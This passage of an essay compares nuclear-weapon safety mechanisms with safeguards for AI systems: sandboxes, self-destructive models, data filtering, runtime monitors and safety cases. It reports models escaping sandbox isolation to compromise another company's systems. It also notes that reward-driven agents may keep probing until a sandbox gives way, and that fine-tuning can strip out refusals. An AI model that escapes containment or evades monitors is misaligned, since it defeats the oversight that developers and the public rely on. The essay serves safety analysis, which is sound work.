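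The figures in the last row rest on different assumptions, although they seem to favour the coded processor. Schön gives the chance of missing an error as roughly 1/A, where A is the 32- or 48-bit key. That estimate depends on wrong results being spread evenly over all possible remainders. Sandia's engineers refused to make a similar assumption about accidents when they chose their patterns.

Casting out nines, for example, misses one of the most natural mistakes, which is swapping two digits. If the pupil writes 4,024 instead of 4,042, the check doesn't catch it, because swapping digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. A well-chosen key avoids obvious problems of this kind, but a particular processor may still tend to make errors that the code detects poorly. *Experiences with Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes* (2016) warns engineers not to "rely blindly on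 coding theory", because it is extremely hard to predict how many errors will escape detection on real hardware.

Chartier gives a theoretical rate of one failure per trillion hours for the coded processor alone, and one per billion hours when communication between the train and the track is included. Almost all of the calculated risk therefore comes from the communication, so improving the processor further would hardly reduce the total.

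A correct signature also does not show that the program is right. If the source code let trains run too close together, the processor would execute it correctly and the controller would accept the result. RATP's suppliers therefore combined the coded processor with the B method for the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. In the B method, engineers prove each step from a mathematical specification to the final code. The suppliers completed all 27,800 proofs for about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code.

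The B method protects the source code from design and coding errors, while the coded processor ensures that the computer executes that code (Le Rail, 2021). Proofs about programs are unreliable on damaged hardware because they assume that the computer executes the code correctly, and the coded processor checks this assumption. The proofs still depend on the specification, which engineers translate from requirements in ordinary language.

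Judged by the four questions, the coded processor handles faults in its processor or memory well, and a fault is unlikely to produce a valid signature. The controller is also quite different from the computer it checks, though both depend on the same specification. The design is weaker on permanence, because a train has to return to service after a repair. It also does not address a severe fire, when stray current might reach the outputs without passing through the controller, whereas a weapon has a barrier and a weaklink for that case.

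The best example of a software stronglink is partly hardware. The software produces evidence that it is running correctly, and the controller acts as the gate.

Schiffel (2011), in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes*, extended the technique to more general programs, including ones whose course can't be fully predicted in advance. She found that coding detects permanent hardware faults better than running the same program twice. A broken adder, for example, may give the same wrong answer both times.

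In 2023 CODESYS, a supplier of industrial control software, announced a product for the following year that would run an ordinary and a coded version of a program in turn on one processor core. The company said customers could use it to build safety controls certified to SIL 3, the second-highest of four industrial safety levels, without certified hardware. The requirements for factory controls are much less severe than those for a weapon in a crash. The University of Stuttgart's *CoPoRust* project is adding support for coded processing to the programming language Rust.

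### Keeping the enabling data outside the computer

In the 2026 paper, Williams instead assumes that the program will at some point jump to the instruction that starts the dangerous action, and tries to ensure that nothing happens when it does. Williams calls this design command interleaving, because steps in the software alternate with steps in the hardware and messages from outside.

For an airlock, it might work like this:

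1. At first, the hardware that opens the outer door cannot accept any settings, because its power or signal lines are off. One line has to go to a high voltage and another to a low one to change this, so a single short circuit is not enough.
2. An astronaut authorizes the opening. The software then lets the hardware accept settings but does not yet send any.
3. Sensors report that the inner door is closed and that the pressure is the same on both sides of the outer door. The software now sends the settings, which include data from the messages it has received.
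4. The final command arrives. The software checks that it has evidence of all three messages and passes on the data that the hardware needs to open the door.

The system never stores its codes in advance. If a fault makes the program jump straight to the last step, the hardware has not received its settings and the program has no valid data to send. As with the unique signal, an accident would have to create the missing information, because it is not already in memory.

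Williams also forbids automatic retries, which are common in other software. A shop's computer that retries a payment may charge the customer twice if the first payment succeeded but the confirmation got lost. If the airlock door fails to open, someone has to authorize another attempt.

Williams analyzes what one or two faults could do from each state of the software and hardware, and concludes that an unauthorized action would need at least three faults. The argument is clear and easy to check, but the paper reports no experiment on a damaged system. The argument also depends on the messages being complex enough that no accident could imitate them. Sandia has a method for choosing its unique signals, but Williams gives no similar method for choosing the messages.

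The calculation of how much protection the design adds also assumes that bits flip independently. Suppose radiation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping any given bit. If the hardware is always ready to respond, the chance of a false signal is about two in a thousand, because either of two bits could cause it. If another bit has to flip first to enable the hardware, Williams multiplies the two chances and gets two in a million. Multiplying them may be reasonable for stray particles, but a fire or a power surge could affect all three bits at once, since they are on the same chip.

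Williams states that the design covers two independent faults that leave the software running, but not three or more, and that it does not protect against a cyberattack. After a fault, the system may also restart and wait for a new authorization, so it lacks the permanent lockup of a single-try stronglink.

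## Trying the same principles on learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. A programmer can point to the line in a gas furnace's control software that opens the valve, but nobody can point to such a line in a learned component. A large language model, for example, turns its input into text using billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program has adjusted to fit its examples. Developers can read every parameter and still not know what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried.

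No one appears to have published a direct comparison between ENDS and trained models. The nearest works borrow from nuclear safety more loosely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, from nuclear reactors. It cautions that the approach suits reactors partly because operators can shut them down to a safe state. A forum post, *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*, starts from the Goldsboro accident to argue for several levels of defence. Comparing a trained model with a stronglink or a weaklink is therefore reasoning by analogy, without experiments designed to test the comparison.

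### Isolation by software

Developers usually test AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions, inside sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that limits what code the agent can run and what it can affect outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

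A metal wall backed by insulation stops stray current from any source because of the physical properties of its materials. A sandbox is mostly software and blocks only what its code excludes, so a mistake in the code is an undocumented opening in the barrier.

Sandia's engineers also had an advantage that developers of AI agents lack, because accidents such as fires don't involve a search for weaknesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of a million possible sequences of actions leads out of a sandbox. A fault that set off one sequence at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of leading out, which is Walske's limit for accidents. But 1,000 agents that each tried 1,000 different sequences, with no repeats, would be certain to find the way out. This could happen even if the agents weren't aiming to escape, because if training has rewarded them for completing tasks, they may keep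 trying until something works.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, accepts that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), such tests found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October with internet access barred. These tests suit the threat because they search for openings as an agent would, but they can't rule out openings that only a more capable model would find.

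Physically disconnecting the network comes closest to an exclusion region, because an unplugged cable carries no data, however capable the model is. A software-enforced perimeter gives less assurance. But complete isolation would make a model useless because nobody could receive its output, just as a perfect barrier would make a weapon useless.

Weapon designers can calculate how much energy a detonator needs and then decide how much leakage to accept. Text has no such threshold, because a paragraph that has no effect on one reader may persuade another to run a program or give away a password.

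### A recogniser that accepts too much

The designers of a stronglink can trace through its mechanical parts why the discriminator rejects every pattern but one. Suppose an engineer replaced the discriminator with a trained recogniser, such as a camera system that opens the gate when an authorized person appears.

Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with 3,011 digits. If the recogniser wrongly accepted only one in a trillion of them, the number of wrongly accepted pictures would still have 2,999 digits. Nobody could list them all, and tests would sample only a tiny fraction.

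A damaged camera, like a damaged circuit, does not produce random output, so an image recogniser might have a very low error rate on randomly chosen pictures and still misread what the camera sends it. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a computer search to create pictures that meant nothing to people but were labelled by leading image recognisers as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Some looked like static and others were repeating patterns.

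Faulty equipment also tends to produce static and repetition. The researchers searched for those pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a fault would produce one of them. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but engineers still have no general way to map everything that a recogniser accepts.

The difficulty is that recognisers are trained to tolerate inputs that are nearly right, such as a face in poor light or a sentence with a spelling mistake. A discriminator, however, has to reject a sequence of 23 correct events followed by a wrong one.

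Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that neural networks, the type of model behind most modern recognisers, do not recognise patterns as humans do. It is therefore difficult to understand how a network reached a decision, and the decision cannot necessarily be replicated. Engineers can identify what makes a steel tooth safe, but what makes a recogniser reject an input is spread across millions of parameters. A recogniser could still advise the person who decides whether to send a unique signal.

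### Models that stop working when someone retrains them

Inoperability has a closer counterpart. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the parameters can remove the refusals by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Some researchers have tried to build models that lose their general abilities if someone does this.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their method SEAM. It relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model reproduces a set of examples better. The method compares two gradients, one for harmful examples and one for ordinary, harmless ones, and trains the model to minimize

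L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd.

The last term, L_sd, measures how similar the directions of the two gradients are. Reducing it makes them point in roughly opposite directions, so a training step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general competence. The first term makes the harmful answers harder to relearn, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it from losing its abilities too soon. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

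The experimenters mainly used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned protected and unprotected copies on 1,000 harmful examples at five strengths, and scored each copy for harmfulness and for performance on general tests. Before the attack, both copies had a harmfulness score of about 5 per cent and a general score of about 51 per cent. The averages over 20 trials were:

| Strength of the retraining | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: general score | Protected: harmfulness | Protected: general score |
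|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest strengths, the protected model's general score fell close to the level of guessing on some of the tests, and it answered harmful requests with strings of disconnected words. At the lower strengths, it mostly kept its abilities and continued to refuse harmful requests.

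A weaklink also has to survive normal use. The protected model did about as well as the original after harmless fine-tuning, scoring 94.4 per cent against 94.0 on one language task and 17.3 against 18.8 on school mathematics.

The collapse may not always come first. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its general score stays above 30. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met both conditions, but three of their additional results did. One came from retraining on kinds of harm that SEAM's own training had left out, and the other two came from newer Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Harmfulness in these cases was between 12 and 18 per cent, compared with 27 to 78 per cent for the unprotected models, so the method still helped.

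SEAM gave almost no protection against attacks that edited the parameters directly instead of retraining the model. Such attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent on the unprotected model. Combining SEAM with another defence reduced their success rate to 36 per cent. A thermal weaklink has a similar gap in a crash without a fire, but its designers can say which physical stresses it responds to, while nobody has a complete list of the ways to alter a model.

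The evidence for the order of failure is also weaker than a comparison of two melting points. It comes from a limited set of experiments, and an attacker can look for a way to restore harmful abilities before the other abilities collapse. The experimenters have not tried the protection on very large models, and they call for tests of attacks designed to get around it.

To test whether the damage was permanent, the researchers retrained a collapsed model on 10,000 examples, passing through the data 50 times. Its general score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8, compared with 51.6 originally. The collapse is therefore hard to reverse in that copy, but someone who has ruined one copy can start again with another copy of the file. Like a multiple-try stronglink, a self-destructive model whose parameters are public can only delay a determined attempt.

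Collapse is also safe only where a useless answer is safe. If a model is steering a vehicle, disconnected output could cause the accident.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers can instead try to keep the dangerous ability from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on certain biological topics before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In some versions, a trained classifier then restored the flagged documents it labelled harmless. The strictest version removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

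The experimenters tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion that each model was trained on.

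This method resembles the removable capsule of the first nuclear weapons more than a weaklink, because it leaves out an essential part instead of relying on one to fail in time. As with a capsule, someone can supply the missing part later. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined several methods.

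Filtering also requires developers to know which text to remove. They can identify documents about a dangerous subject more easily than the text from which a model learns a general skill, such as persuasion or programming, that has both harmless and harmful uses.

Both methods mainly address deliberate misuse, which weapons guard against with permissive action links rather than weaklinks. Neither experiment tested how a model behaves when its hardware is damaged.

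### Two models with the same mistakes

If one model can't be made predictable enough, a developer might use a second model to check it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several safeguards because no single technique gives enough assurance, and examines how much their failures overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured one kind of overlap, how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with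 13 per cent by chance.

Models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company or had the same basic design. More surprisingly, the errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

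To see what this does to a safeguard, suppose that a system acts only if two models choose the same answer, and that each is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. The 10 per cent is invented. If the models err independently and pick wrong answers at random, the system acts on a wrong answer with a probability of

0.10 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0033, or about one in 300.

With the measured rate of agreement, this becomes

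0.10 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.006.

The models may also find the same questions difficult. Kim and colleagues report how often models agree when both are wrong, which does not reveal how often both are wrong. If the second model fails on half of the questions that defeat the first, another invented figure, the probability is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03.

The second model then cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, rather than to about a third of 1 per cent. As with stronglinks that share a weakness, a third model of the same kind would probably add little.

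These were ordinary examination questions, so the figures do not measure how often two models would miss the same dangerous action. The study also found that a model used as a grader gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it marks the mistakes they share with it as correct. Brewer's advice to use parts that work in different ways suggests using a second safeguard that is not a learned model.

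### A simple gate around a complicated model

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for control systems. A complicated controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a much simpler one, which engineers can analyze thoroughly, stands by. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a backup that used the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

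Aviation engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance. It suits a learned controller because the proof of safety does not depend on what the controller proposes. Suppose that a trained model drives a delivery vehicle at a steady 20 metres per second, and that the brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. The vehicle then needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres first. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes once an obstacle is 50 metres away. A real monitor would need a further margin for wet roads and worn brakes, and for any acceleration during the half second.

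This comes closer to a stronglink than anything inside the model. Like the controller in the French railway system, the monitor is a simple device outside the computer it checks. Engineers can examine its rule completely, and it is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes. It usually lacks permanent lockup, because a vehicle has to move off again once the road is clear. It also needs a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a vehicle can, so its backup controller has to keep working, whereas a closed stronglink only has to stay closed.

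The monitor can check only what it can measure. Radar can give it the distance to an obstacle independently of the trained vision system that guides the vehicle. If the monitor gets the distance from that vision system instead, it will not brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

Language models make this limit more serious, because whether an action is harmful often depends on what it means. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a simple gate allows payments of up to $100 to suppliers on an approved list. The gate will stop a payment of $10,000, or one to a stranger. With a counter added, it will also stop a thousand payments of $90. But it will not detect a single $90 invoice for goods that nobody ordered. A simple rule also could not be used to determine whether a program written by the model contains a hidden flaw.

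Another trained model can attempt such judgements, and OpenAI uses monitors that look for signs of trouble in a model's reasoning and actions. How well they work depends partly on the model they watch, since a plan to cheat is easier to catch when it appears in the model's reasoning. Such a monitor can examine far more than a simple gate can, but it reintroduces the problems of unmapped inputs and shared errors that come with learned components. A developer can use both, provided that the monitor cannot override the simple gate on any action whose limits somebody can write down.

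### Asking the model for a proof

Some researchers want to widen what a simple gate can judge. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

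Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a powerful model that nobody trusts could produce both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program could check the proof and block the plan if any step of the proof were wrong. A valid proof would serve as the unique signal. It would also be harder to fake, because a hostile party can copy a published pattern but cannot write a proof of a false statement that a sound checker would accept.

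Critics doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a mathematical model gives no comparable guarantee about the physical world, and that sufficiently detailed models of things like the human body are far out of reach.

The specification may also be wrong. In October 1960 the US early-warning radar at Thule picked up the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. *The Moonrise Problem* points out that engineers who don't think to allow for the moon in the program won't think to put it in the specification either. It nevertheless holds that engineers could in principle prove that software will handle complications they never considered.

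The disagreement matters least for simple physical systems. The braking rule already has a small world model (the equation for stopping distance) and a specification (do not hit the obstacle), and engineers can test both on a track. Nobody has a comparable equation for the effects of a persuasive letter or a new piece of software, so the proposal remains a research programme for those cases.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

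Developers without a proof can still set out their reasons and invite others to attack them, as Sandia's designers do. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the practice of such industries to rethink how AI developers should build safety cases.

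In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Developers would then have to argue for safety before release, which makes sense if a model can cause harm while still in training. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that OpenAI already writes explicit safety cases before runs it expects to raise capability significantly (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*).

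*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that people whose task is to argue for safety may reason towards the answer they want. Another contributor, Joshua Clymer, values safety cases mainly because they make researchers think more clearly. He points out that a problem may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations.

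Sandia addressed the first problem with a group of assessors who had their own managers and funding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, has similarly proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this. For the second problem, Sandia relied on physical properties it could measure in a few tests, but developers of trained models have not yet found an equivalent.

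On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but its published scores come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.
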